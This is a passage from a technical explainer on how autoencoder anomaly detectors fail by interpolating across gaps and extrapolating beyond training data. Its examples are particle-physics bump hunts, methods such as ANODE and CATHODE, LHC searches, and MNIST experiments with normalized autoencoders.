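The existence theorem that Kvalheim and Sontag prove in *Why should autoencoders work?* explains how autoencoders can do well in practice despite these obstructions. For any δ > 0, the region where reconstruction may fail can be chosen to contain no training points and to have a length, area or volume less than δ. For every ε > 0, some encoder and decoder with a code of k numbers then have an error below ε everywhere outside that region. The mean squared error over the whole manifold can therefore also be as small as one likes. The data may lie on several separate manifolds, each with at most k dimensions.

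The largest error can't be made arbitrarily small. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that, for a smooth manifold of k dimensions that has finite extent and no edge, it is at least the manifold's reach. The reach is the greatest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The largest error on this circle is therefore at least 1, which agrees with the argument about opposite points.

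An experiment in the 2025 paper shows how the average error can be small even when the maximum is large. The encoder gave every point on a circle its own code except within about 0.014 radians on either side of a cut, or 0.45 per cent of the circle. If the outputs for that arc cover the circle evenly, their mean squared error is 2, but this adds only 0.009 to the average over the whole circle. Because the arc is so short, the output must move round the circle more than 200 times as fast as the input. Such steep functions may be hard to learn. Batson and colleagues found that the break shrank very slowly as training continued.

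Under the theorem, an autoencoder can make false alarms rare on such a closed manifold but can't rule them out. This doesn't help with missed anomalies, because an autoencoder that meets the theorem's standard also reconstructs nearly everything in the gaps.

Batson and colleagues suggest another way to reduce false alarms, which is to train many networks from different random starting points and use the output with the median error for each input. If the breaks fall in different places, few inputs will have a high median error. But they expect every network to fill in a missing ring. On the sphere without its equator, the median error would probably be low even for the few anomalies that each network detects near its own break.

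### Codes with the shape of the data

If the break comes from forcing a closed shape into a flat code, making the code closed too should remove it. For a sphere, the encoder produces three numbers and divides them by the length of the vector they form, so every code lies on a sphere. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, found that this removed the break. Their network with the spherical code had only one hidden layer on each side of the code, while a much deeper network with a flat two-number code still had the break. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain it.

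They then tested the method on simulated decays of the top quark, a heavy particle. In the normal decays, the top quark splits in two steps into three lighter quarks. The momenta of these quarks form a four-dimensional manifold with the topology of two spheres combined. The anomalies were decays in a single step, whose manifold has five dimensions. The researchers used both the exact momenta of the quarks and momenta estimated from jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten training runs:

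| Code | Dimensions | Exact momenta | Momenta from jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 0.845 | 0.694 |
| Flat | 4 | 0.942 | 0.725 |
| Two spheres | 4 | 0.947 | 0.732 |
| Flat | 5 | 0.870 | 0.549 |
| Five-dimensional sphere | 5 | 0.861 | 0.545 |

Matching the topology raised the AUROC by only 0.005 on exact momenta and 0.007 on momenta from jets, though Ngairangbam and colleagues call the improvement significant. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the flat four-dimensional network, which was 0.005 and 0.010. The clearer benefit was consistency between runs, since the standard deviation on exact momenta fell to 0.0002. The number of dimensions affected the AUROC far more. A fifth dimension lowered the error on normal decays but also let the network rebuild the anomalies, and the AUROC on momenta from jets fell almost to chance.

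Even when a code has the right shape, training doesn't always use it properly. Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, trained autoencoders with circular codes on images of a rotating L-shaped block, teapot and aeroplane. A plain autoencoder learned a continuous code with one value for each angle in 2 of 15 runs on the block, and in none of the 15 runs on the teapot or the aeroplane. Often the curve of codes crossed itself in a figure of eight before the network projected it onto the circle. This left two jumps in the code, with poor reconstruction near each. They also built a model that gives each image a probability distribution over the circle with several possible peaks, so that the code can switch between peaks during training. With a stronger penalty on its codes, this model succeeded in 9 of 15 runs on the block, 13 on the teapot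 and 7 on the aeroplane.

None of this makes an anomaly in a gap easier to detect. Ngairangbam and colleagues expect an autoencoder to rebuild anomalies that lie within the normal manifold, and they mainly consider anomalies that lie at least partly outside it. A spherical code might make more of the missing equator look normal. Without a forced break, the network could rebuild the whole ring, including the one patch where a flat code gives a high error. On the circle with a sparse arc, a circular code would likewise remove the cause of the high error that looked like a successful detection.

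## A simulated search for a new particle

Batson and colleagues studied circles, spheres and bowls to explain why an autoencoder had failed in a simulated search for a new particle. They had trained it on simulated collisions, and it reconstructed the new particle's decays as accurately as ordinary events.

### How a bump reveals a particle

A heavy, unstable particle usually decays before it can reach a detector, so physicists observe only the lighter particles it turns into. From the total energy E and total momentum p of these products, they compute the invariant mass m, in units where the speed of light is 1:

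m² = E² − p²

A decay conserves energy and momentum, so the products of a particle of mass m have a combined invariant mass of m, apart from a small natural spread and measurement error. Other processes yield the same kinds of products, but with invariant masses spread smoothly over a wide range. Physicists call these events the background and the decays of the new particle the signal. In a histogram of invariant masses, the signal forms a narrow bump on the smooth background, which is why they call such a search a bump hunt.

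A bump hunt already relies on interpolation. Physicists choose a narrow range of masses, the signal region, and fit a smooth curve to the number of events in the sidebands, the ranges on either side. The curve predicts the number of background events in the signal region. Suppose two sidebands of the same width as the signal region contain 1,100 and 900 events. A straight line predicts 1,000 events in the signal region, and chance makes this count vary by about √1,000, or 32. If the region contains 1,160 events, the excess is five times this standard deviation (5σ), the usual requirement for a discovery. In general, S signal events among B background events have a significance of about S/√B.

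Every event in the bump can look ordinary on its own. Some background events have the same invariant mass by chance, and their products can have exactly the same energies and directions as the new particle's products. The signal therefore lies on the same data manifold as the background, concentrated in a thin slice of it.

### Three particles and a missing slice

In the simulation, each collision produces three massless particles: Y, its antiparticle Ȳ, and Z. Y could be a muon and Z a photon, if the collision has so much energy that the muon's mass hardly matters. The new particle, X, decays into Y and Ȳ.

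Each of the three products has an energy and three components of momentum, so an event consists of 12 numbers. Conservation of energy and momentum gives four equations relating these numbers. Each product is also massless, so its energy equals the size of its momentum, which gives three more equations. This leaves 12 − 7 = 5 independent numbers, so the events lie on a five-dimensional manifold, known as phase space. Batson and colleagues therefore used a latent dimension of 5.

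They set the total energy of each collision to 1 and the mass of X to 0.5, so the squared invariant mass of a signal pair is 0.25. One of the 12 inputs is enough to identify this value. If Z has energy E_Z, the pair has the remaining energy, 1 − E_Z, and a total momentum of size E_Z in the opposite direction. Therefore

m² = (1 − E_Z)² − E_Z² = 1 − 2E_Z

and every signal event has E_Z = 0.375.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on 100,000 events spread evenly over phase space, excluding those in which the pair's squared mass was within 10 per cent of 0.25. In terms of Z, they excluded energies from 0.3625 to 0.3875, a range that contains 7.5 per cent of evenly spread events. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units on each side of the code, one more layer per side than in most of the experiments on simple shapes, so that a lack of capacity would not limit its performance.

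They then compared the network's reconstruction errors on two sets of new events. The background set had the same gap as the training data. The events in the signal set all had a squared mass of exactly 0.25 and were otherwise spread evenly. The two error distributions were almost identical, although the training data contained no events with the mass of X.

The parabola helps to explain why. Consider events in which Y and Ȳ share their energy equally and the directions of the axes are fixed. As E_Z changes, all the inputs change linearly except the sideways momenta of Y and Ȳ, which are +½√(1 − 2E_Z) and −½√(1 − 2E_Z). Their size is 0.2622 at one edge of the gap and 0.2372 at the other, so a straight line between the edges gives 0.2497 at the centre, where the true value is 0.25. The squared distance between the line and the true event there is about 0.0000002, while the highest errors in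 the experiment were about 0.05. For these events, the autoencoder could therefore fill the gap far less accurately than a straight line and still make the signal look normal.

The few signal events with high errors had them only because they lay near a break in the network's reconstruction. Phase space has the topology of a five-dimensional sphere, so the reconstruction had to break somewhere, and it broke near the edge of the gap.

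### What an error threshold would keep

Batson and colleagues calculated the effect of keeping only events with a squared error above 0.01. This threshold would keep 0.074 per cent of the signal and about 0.033 per cent of the background. The signal's share of the remaining events would roughly double, but on average only one in 1,350 decays of X would pass.

Suppose that a dataset contains 300 signal events and 100,000 background events. The table compares the error threshold with a plain selection on mass, using the same 10 per cent range that the researchers had removed from training:

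| Events kept | Signal | Background | S/√B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 100,000 | 0.95 |
| Squared error above 0.01 | 0.2 | 33 | 0.04 |
| Squared mass within 10% of 0.25 | 300 | 7,500 | 3.5 |

The error threshold makes the significance about 25 times smaller, while the selection on mass makes it almost 4 times larger. The last row assumes that we know which mass range to search. In a real search, physicists try many ranges and must allow for the greater chance of a random excess in one of them. An autoencoder that gave high errors throughout the gap would have matched the result in the last row, which is roughly the result a detector's operator would hope for after removing that range from training.

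Even such an autoencoder could not have separated the signal from background events of the same mass. Batson and colleagues drew the signal evenly from the slice of phase space at that mass, and their background would also be spread evenly there if it had no gap. The two kinds of event would then have the same distribution within the slice, so no score computed from one event at a time could distinguish them, and only the number of events would be abnormal.

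### Checks on the result

Changing the latent dimension did not help. With codes of more than five numbers, the network rebuilt both sets almost perfectly, and the remaining high errors were more common in the background. With fewer than five, both sets had many high errors, and their error distributions were nearly the same. Shorter or longer training did not separate the two distributions either.

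To make the test more realistic, the researchers blurred every energy and momentum by 1 per cent, as a particle detector might, and gave the mass of X a natural spread of 0.5 per cent. The results were the same. They also trained a network on the whole of phase space. This network produced high errors less often for the signal than for the background, because the break could fall anywhere and was unlikely to fall on the signal's slice.

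Combining many networks could remove the high errors at the breaks, as on the sphere, but it would not reveal the signal. Batson and colleagues expect every network to interpolate through the signal region.

The experiment is simplified. Its inputs are the momenta of simulated particles, which approximate what an instrument records for muons but not for quarks, whose energy ends up in jets. Real collisions fall in some parts of phase space much more often than in others, and the researchers left the effect of this uneven sampling to later work. The networks were small, and the experiment covered a single narrow gap. A larger network might fill the gap differently, but the signal would stand out only if the network filled it much less accurately than a straight line would.

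Some evidence also comes from a harder test, the LHC Olympics, a competition to find signals hidden in simulated data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator. Batson and colleagues report that no autoencoder found a true anomaly before the organisers revealed the answers, and that several found false ones in a dataset that contained only background. The data consisted of jets, on which the autoencoders could have failed for other reasons, so the result doesn't show that interpolation was to blame.

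### Interpolating the background on purpose

If a network can predict events in the signal region without having seen any of them, physicists can use the prediction to estimate the background. Nachman and Shih (2020) proposed such a method, ANODE, in *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation*. It extends the bump hunt beyond the number of events to their other features, such as the masses and shapes of the jets.

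Let m be the invariant mass and x the list of other features. ANODE first trains a normalizing flow on events from the sidebands. The flow learns p_background(x|m), the density of the features at each mass. Because m is an input to the flow, physicists can then set it to a value in the signal region, and the flow returns an interpolated density there. A second flow learns p_data(x|m) from the events actually observed in the signal region. The score is the ratio of the two densities:

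R(x|m) = p_data(x|m) / p_background(x|m)

If the region contains only background and both estimates are accurate, R is 1 everywhere. If a fraction f of the events are signal, then

R = 1 − f + f · p_signal(x|m) / p_background(x|m)

Suppose f is 0.6 per cent and, for some combination of features, the signal is 500 times as dense as the background. Then R = 0.994 + 3, or about 4, so there are about four times as many events with these features as the background alone would produce. Physicists keep the events with a high R and look for a bump among them. In simulated data from the LHC Olympics, Nachman and Shih increased the significance of a bump by a factor of up to 7.

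Both methods depend on the same smooth interpolation. An autoencoder compares the result with the event itself, so accurate interpolation lowers an anomaly's score. ANODE instead compares the interpolated density with p_data, the density of events recorded in the signal region, so accurate interpolation makes an excess easier to detect. This only works for anomalies that occur often enough to form an excess, because a single isolated event provides almost no information about p_data.

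ANODE would not have helped find Batson and colleagues' particle. The signal and background had the same distribution at any given mass, so R would be 1 for every event. Physicists would then have to compare the number of events with the expected background, which is also predicted by interpolation. Density ratios help only when the signal differs from the background in features other than mass, but they can do so even if no single event is conclusive.

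The method also needs the background to change smoothly with mass. *Anomaly Detection in Presence of Irrelevant Features*, a 2023 paper on detectors of this kind, points out that physicists would otherwise have no reason to trust the interpolated density. If the background changed abruptly inside the signal region, the flow would smooth over the change, and physicists might mistake the change for a new particle.

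### From two densities to one classifier

ANODE has to learn the density of the observed events, including any sharp peak that the signal produces. Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues (2021) avoided this difficult step in *Classifying Anomalies Through Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)*. Their method, CATHODE, also trains a flow on the sidebands. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025) notes that these contain so little signal that learning their distribution is nearly the same as learning the background's. CATHODE then uses the flow to generate artificial background events in the signal region's mass range, and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the real events there.

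The classifier learns the density ratio without estimating either density separately. If real and artificial events have equal total weight in training, the best possible output for an event with features x is the probability that it is real:

c(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_background(x)]

Rearranging gives c/(1 − c) = p_data/p_background, which Duarte and colleagues call the likelihood-ratio trick. An output of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 4. If there is no signal and the interpolation is accurate, the two samples have the same distribution, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

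Hallin and colleagues tested the method on simulated pairs of jets, with a new particle of mass 3.5 TeV (1 teraelectronvolt, or TeV, is roughly the mass of a thousand protons). The signal region contained 772 signal events and 121,352 background events, giving a significance of 2.2σ before any selection. At the best threshold, CATHODE multiplied the significance by 14 and ANODE multiplied it by 6.5. The researchers needed the true labels to find that threshold, so a real search may not achieve the full gain.

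They also trained a classifier with perfectly simulated background events in place of the interpolated ones. CATHODE did essentially as well, so interpolation barely reduced its performance on these data. When the number of signal events was below about 0.25 per cent of the number of background events, none of the anomaly detection methods reached 3σ. The classifier with perfect background declined in the same way, which suggests that the scarcity of signal caused the limit.

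Comparing CATHODE with a simpler method, CWoLa Hunting, shows what the interpolation contributes. CWoLa Hunting trains a classifier to distinguish events in the signal region directly from those in the sidebands. On the original data, it multiplied the significance by up to 11. Hallin and colleagues then added a tenth of the pair's invariant mass to two of the features. CWoLa Hunting failed completely, because its classifier could now use mass to separate sideband events from those in the signal region. CATHODE still multiplied the significance by about 10, because its artificial events had masses from the signal region and features shifted to match.

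### Searches in real collisions

Two collaborations at the LHC have since used interpolated backgrounds to search real data for heavy particles that decay into pairs of jets, but neither found one.

In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) applied CATHODE and four other methods to collisions from 2016 to 2018. CATHODE's largest excess was 2.2σ, at a mass of 2.3 TeV. A version that also used signs of bottom quarks in the jets gave 2.9σ at the same mass. These are local significances, which don't account for the number of masses and methods the physicists tried, and the collaboration did not consider either excess significant.

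No new particle has been discovered, so the evidence that the methods work comes from simulated signals. The CMS Collaboration simulated a 3 TeV particle whose decay gives each jet two cores. It estimated that CATHODE would reach 5σ at a production rate 2.9 times lower than a conventional selection for such jets would need. The advantage depended on both jets being unusual. When only one jet was unusual, even the best anomaly detection method set limits on a 3 TeV particle that were two to three times weaker than those from a plain bump hunt.

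Two of the other four methods used an autoencoder. One of them, which took its anomaly score from the autoencoder alone, did well on some signals. For a 3 TeV particle whose decay gives each jet six cores, it improved the expected limit by a factor of 7.1 over a plain bump hunt, more than any other method. This is compatible with the failure in the simulated search for X, because the autoencoder examined the particles inside each jet, where such a signal differs from the background, and the physicists looked for the bump in the pair's invariant mass separately. They also adjusted the error threshold at each mass. A fixed threshold would have selected too many high-mass events, which were rare in the training data, and distorted the histogram.

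In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) predicted the background in two other ways, using collisions from 2015 to 2018. The first, SALAD, starts from simulated events. A classifier learns to distinguish simulated events from real ones in the sidebands, and its output A gives each simulated event in the signal region a weight of A/(1 − A), so an event with A = 0.6 counts 1.5 times. The second, CURTAINs, takes real sideband events and uses a flow to change their features to those expected at a mass in the signal region. Like CATHODE, both methods then train a classifier to distinguish the predicted background from the observed events.

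The largest excesses were 1.24σ with SALAD and 1.26σ with CURTAINs. In the lowest mass region, both methods found fewer events than predicted, by 2.98σ with SALAD and 2.54σ with CURTAINs. When the ATLAS Collaboration added simulated signals strong enough to reach 3σ by a perfect count alone, both methods raised most of them above that level.

ATLAS planned to search eight overlapping mass regions but used only seven, because the lowest failed tests on data with little or no signal. The physicists attribute the failure to the relation between the pair's invariant mass and the masses of the individual jets, which differs between low and high masses and makes the background harder to predict in the lowest region.

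Errors in the predicted background can hide a real particle as well as produce a false signal. ATLAS considers a loss of sensitivity more likely than a false signal, because a classifier may learn those errors instead of the signal. Methods that score events by a learned density need similar checks. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) uses a flow's density directly as the anomaly score, and tests whether correlations between jet features and invariant mass could cause the selection to create a bump. The tests include retraining the flow with the mass dependence removed and comparing its results with those on randomly permuted data.

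## Handwritten digits and synthetic clusters outside the training set

The missing slice in the search for X had training events on both sides. An autoencoder can also return a low error for an input far beyond the outermost training example, as the refrigerated lorry's autoencoder did for a fire at 60 °C. These two kinds of low error have different causes, and a change to the network can fix one but not the other. Bouman and Heskes studied both through a proof about linear networks and experiments on synthetic points and handwritten digits.

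### Perfect reconstruction at any distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data without a neural network. It keeps the k directions in which the training data vary most and ignores the rest. Each input x is a row of n numbers, with the training data's average subtracted. The columns of the matrix V are the k directions, written as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The code of x is xV, and its reconstruction is xVVᵀ.

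The subspace that PCA has learned consists of all inputs of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is any list of k numbers. Because the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Therefore

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

PCA reconstructs the point *a* perfectly, no matter how large *c* is. Because the training set is finite, a large enough *c* puts *a* arbitrarily far from every training example, yet the reconstruction error stays at zero. More normal data from the same subspace would not help, because it would not change the subspace.

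A linear autoencoder, whose units apply no activation function, fails in the same way. At the minimum of its training loss, the encoder multiplies the input by VC and the decoder multiplies the code by C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is an invertible matrix. C and its inverse cancel, which leaves VVᵀ again. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to networks that add a constant in each layer. Training sets these constants to subtract the average of the data and add it back at the end.

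Suppose the normal inputs are pairs (α, α) with α between −5 and 5. PCA with k = 1 learns the diagonal, so it replaces both numbers with their average. A simple ReLU autoencoder can do the same for the normal pairs. Its code is max(0, average + 6), and its decoder subtracts 6 and outputs the result twice.

| Input | Distance to nearest normal pair | Error of PCA | Error of ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
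| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1000, 1000) | 1,407 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1000, −1000) | 1,407 | 0 | 988,036 |

Both detectors would flag (3, 4) before (1000, 1000). The ReLU network does flag (−1000, −1000), because its unit switches off below −6 and its output then stays at (−6, −6).

### Straight lines beyond the data

Larger ReLU networks also become linear far from the data. A finite network has only finitely many kinks along any line, so after the last one its output changes at a constant rate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that this makes classifiers overconfident, because the class scores usually grow at different rates and one class ends up with nearly all the probability.

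Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the last kink is usually close enough to the training data to matter in practice. They trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths to predict curved functions, then examined the predictions just outside the training range along lines from the origin. A straight line always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved that, in infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope along any such line approaches a constant, and that the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

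A straight line is not enough to hide an anomaly, because the line must also have the right slope. Suppose an autoencoder copies some point on the diagonal exactly, and its output moves by s·h when both numbers in the input increase by h. The error is then

E = (1 − s)²·h²

The error stays below a threshold of 0.1 up to h = 0.32/|1 − s|. That distance is about 16 units from the point if s = 0.98, but only 0.6 if s = 0.5. The error is zero at every distance only if the slope is exactly 1. Xu and colleagues prove that their networks learn the correct slope for a linear target if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Reproducing the input is a linear target, but their proof concerns networks without a narrow code, so it doesn't establish what slope an autoencoder will learn.

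A sigmoid unit rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so it does not continue in a straight line forever. Once its units have levelled off, the network returns nearly the same output however far the input moves, so the error grows. Bouman and Heskes generalize from this that activation functions without kinks usually suit anomaly detection better, though they make deep networks harder to train. A result in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) suggests that levelling off matters more than smoothness. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that approaches zero on one side and a rising straight line on the other, so a network of GELU units might be expected to flatten on one side of the data. In a test of extrapolation, it diverged on both sides.

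### One cluster and two clusters

Bouman and Heskes tested whether training produces such regions by fitting small autoencoders with a one-number code to points in the plane. One dataset was a bell-shaped cluster of 100 points, another was two such clusters, and a third was a noisy band along the parabola y = x². They then mapped the error over the plane and marked every place where it was below 0.1.

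With ReLU units, the network trained on one cluster had lower reconstruction error in one area well outside the data than in much of the area occupied by normal points. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but the error was still low enough to cause concern. The networks trained on the parabola had even larger areas of near-perfect reconstruction beyond its ends. With sigmoid units, the low-error area for the single cluster extended only from the first point to the last.

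With two clusters of normal data, the ReLU network reconstructed points in an area between them well, and the sigmoid network had a strip of low error that crossed the gap at right angles to the line joining the clusters. The lowest error was still at a normal point, but a substantial part of the strip had a lower error than many normal points. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid units fixed the failure far from the data but not the one between the clusters.

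The output changes continuously across the gap, as it does between the attractors of a memorizing network, so the network must copy some point on the line joining the clusters. Applying the formula for E to one coordinate gives a rough width for the strip. With a slope of 10 at the crossing and a threshold of 0.1, the strip extends only 0.035 to either side. A network that separates two clusters sharply can therefore still miss some anomalies between them, but only in a narrow range.

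### Images constructed to score as normal

For the MNIST digits, Bouman and Heskes used a convolutional autoencoder, which processes images with small filters. They limited its code to two numbers to rule out the identity shortcut as an explanation. To look for undetected anomalies, they chose a grid of codes, decoded each into an image, and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on that image.

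They trained one network on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and found a low-error region outside the area where the codes of real digits lay. An image from this region had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. The image shared some features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. In a second network, trained on 0 and 1, they found a very small region where the codes of the two digits met. An image from there mixed features of both and had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. (An average over pixels with values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so these errors are probably sums over the whole image.)

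Any threshold that flagged either constructed image would also flag every normal image used to compute the minimum. Someone trying to evade the detector could search for such images in the same way. These results prove that serious misses exist in a network with a very narrow code, but they give little evidence of how often a naturally occurring anomaly would go undetected.

One reason is that the search favours the constructed images. They are outputs of the decoder, so the network rebuilds them perfectly whenever the encoder returns the code they came from. A real digit has details of slant and stroke that don't fit into the two numbers of the code, so its error can't fall as low. The ratio of about 600 between 8.47 and 0.014 therefore partly reflects how badly this network rebuilds real digits. To have a low error, a smudge or a foreign letter would have to be close to the two-dimensional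 surface of images that the decoder can produce, and the experiment doesn't show how likely that is.

Depending on the random seed and the choice of digits, Bouman and Heskes sometimes couldn't easily find such a region, and in some runs a region disappeared after one epoch and came back in the next. Another low-error region of the network trained on 0 and 1 contained an unusual diagonal 1, which a user would want the network to accept as normal. Bouman and Heskes conclude that a user can't tell from normal data alone whether a particular network will miss future anomalies. They recommend at least searching a trained network for such regions, using gradients to guide the search when the code has too many dimensions for a grid search.

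### Real digits left out of training

In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) use the term "outlier reconstruction" for a low reconstruction error on an input that the detector should have flagged, whatever the cause. Their evidence comes from images that were not designed to fool the network. For each MNIST digit, they trained a detector on the other nine and measured how well it recognized the missing digit as an anomaly.

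An ordinary autoencoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.677. It detected eights well (0.902), but it detected sevens (0.542) and nines (0.537) barely better than chance. The AUROC for ones was 0.131, far below chance. A one is a simpler shape than most digits, so its position relative to the training data may not be the main reason for its low reconstruction error.

Yoon and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar input. The first is to interpolate smoothly between clusters. They reproduced this with two separate patches of points in the plane, and anomalies between the patches had smaller reconstruction errors than some normal points. The second is recombination, in which the network rebuilds each part of an image separately and cannot detect whether the parts belong together. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

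To test recombination, Yoon and colleagues joined the top half of one digit to the bottom half of another, with a blank strip between them. They also made images in which one half of a digit was blank. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits had an AUROC of 0.761 on the joined halves and only 0.523 on the half-blank images. It could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it was not copying every input. They note that these images lie outside the convex hull of the training digits, so an explanation based on averages of whole training images doesn't apply to them. A better comparison is the linear autoencoder that learned lists of the forms (a, 0, 0) and (0, b, 0) and could then rebuild (1, 1, 0). The half-blank images may also have been harder to detect because an empty area is easy to rebuild.

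### Reconstruction error as energy

An autoencoder's ordinary training loss does not penalize it for reconstructing an anomaly well. Hein and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in image classifiers by training them to have low confidence far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that outweighs the others in those regions. For autoencoders, Yoon and colleagues proposed the normalized autoencoder, which turns the reconstruction error into a probability density.

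They treat the error E(x) as an energy, a quantity that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones. The density of an input is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a positive constant called the temperature, and Ω is the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the density integrate to one. If the network rebuilds an anomaly well, that anomaly takes up probability that the training data could have had.

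Training minimizes the average of −log p(x) over the training data, which equals the average of E(x)/T plus log Ω. The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss, apart from the factor 1/T. To see what the second does, let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the network's weights:

∇ log Ω = (1/Ω) ∫ ∇exp(−E(x)/T) dx = −∫ p(x) ∇E(x)/T dx

The right-hand side is the negative of the average gradient of the error over inputs drawn from the model's density p. Each training step therefore lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples from the model. The two effects cancel once the model's density matches that of the data.

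Suppose that only three inputs exist and T = 1. All the training data consist of input A, which the network rebuilds without error. B and C are anomalies. The network also rebuilds B without error, but its error on C is 3. The values of exp(−E) for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0.05, so the model draws A and B 49 per cent of the time each and C 2 per cent of the time. Training then raises the error mainly on B. Once B's error has also reached 3, the model assigns A a probability of 91 per cent. This training needs no label marking B as an anomaly, because B's low error is enough to make it appear among the samples.

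This also rules out the perfect score for (1000, 1000) on the diagonal. A network that copies the whole diagonal has zero error along an infinite line, so Ω is infinite and the formula gives no valid density. Yoon and colleagues show that p is a bell curve for a linear autoencoder whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. If α is spread evenly between −5 and 5 and T = 1, the bell curve matches the data along the diagonal when, for example, the network shrinks inputs there by about 17 per cent. The squared distance between input and output is then 1.5 for (5, 5) and 60,000 for (1000, 1000).

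Since log p(x) equals −E(x)/T minus a constant, inputs with higher reconstruction error E(x) have lower likelihood. If training succeeded completely, rare inputs would therefore have higher error than common ones, even on a straight stretch of the data manifold.

### How training finds well-reconstructed anomalies

Drawing samples from p is hard because nobody can compute Ω for images. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin Monte Carlo, which starts from an input and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest, then adds a little random noise. After enough steps, the inputs it visits approximately follow the density p. There is time for only a few dozen steps during training, so the result depends on the starting point.

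Contrastive divergence, an established method, starts its samples at training examples, so they stay near the data and never reach low-error regions further away. In a test with eight clusters in the plane, it left a low-error region in the middle. Another method continues from the samples of the previous training step. Its samples tended to gather in a few of the clusters, and occasionally restarting from random noise did not produce an accurate density either.

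Yoon and colleagues instead look for starting points in the space of codes, because any input that the autoencoder reconstructs well must lie close to some output of the decoder. They first run a chain of steps that changes the code z to lower the error of the decoded image g(z). A second chain starts from the final decoded image and changes its pixels directly. Training the normalized autoencoder includes this search and raises the error on the images found. Bouman and Heskes later looked for undetected anomalies in much the same way, by measuring the error of decoded images.

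In the tests with one digit left out, the normalized autoencoder raised the mean AUROC from 0.677 to 0.955, with a low of 0.919 for ones. The same network trained with contrastive divergence reached only 0.679, so the improvement depended on where the search for samples began. The normalized autoencoder also detected the joined halves (AUROC 0.992) and the half-blank digits (0.999).

The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is less one-sided if both can use their best latent dimension. Yoon and colleagues chose the settings in the main experiment by how well each detector recognized plain grey images. In a separate test with nines as the anomaly, they varied the latent dimension and trained the normalized version for only 20 epochs:

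| Latent dimension | AUROC, ordinary autoencoder | AUROC, normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.723 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.926 |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.884 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.830 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.732 |

The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.537 at detecting nines in the main experiment, partly because its code size was badly chosen. It did far better with eight numbers in its code, its best result, but an engineer without labelled nines would not know to choose that size. The normalized version beat that result at every code size from 16 to 128, but normalization made detection worse at sizes of eight or fewer.

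The ordinary autoencoder rebuilt nines well only when its code was large. Yoon and colleagues suspect that a large code lets the network represent the parts of a digit separately. If so, the network misses nines more because it recombines those parts than because it interpolates directly between two neighbouring digits. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recommends compressing the code as far as possible while the network can still rebuild what it needs to. The drop from 0.825 to 0.626 when the code shrinks from eight numbers to two is consistent with that limit on compression. The images that Bouman and Heskes constructed show that an autoencoder can still miss unfamiliar inputs even with a two-number code.

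### Cost and instability

Once trained, a normalized autoencoder scores an input as quickly as an ordinary one. Training is much slower, because each sample takes dozens of steps and every step requires at least as much computation as an ordinary training update. On MNIST, Yoon and colleagues first prepared the network with 100 epochs of ordinary training. The 50 epochs of normalized training that followed took 10 minutes each on a single Tesla V100 GPU, more than eight hours in total.

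That preparation was essential. In a shorter test with nines as the anomaly, the AUROC was 0.552 without it and 0.945 after 50 epochs of it. Using a spherical code also raised the AUROC, from 0.662 to 0.957. The researchers had to penalize large errors among the samples, because training could otherwise lower its loss by increasing those errors without limit.

The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, found the same instability on simulated particle jets. They first used the average error of the data minus the average error of the samples as the loss. It became negative, and later both errors grew out of control. They changed the loss so that it was smallest when the two averages were equal. Training became more stable, and detection improved until about epoch 4,000. After that, the low-error region slowly spread beyond the data, and the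 network began to reconstruct anomalies again.

The loss did not show the problem because it compared only the size of the errors, not where the samples lay. In the lorry's case, a sample at (60, 60) and a normal reading at (−20, −20) both have zero error, although they are 113 units apart. Stopping at the right moment would have required labelled anomalies, which the method is not supposed to need.

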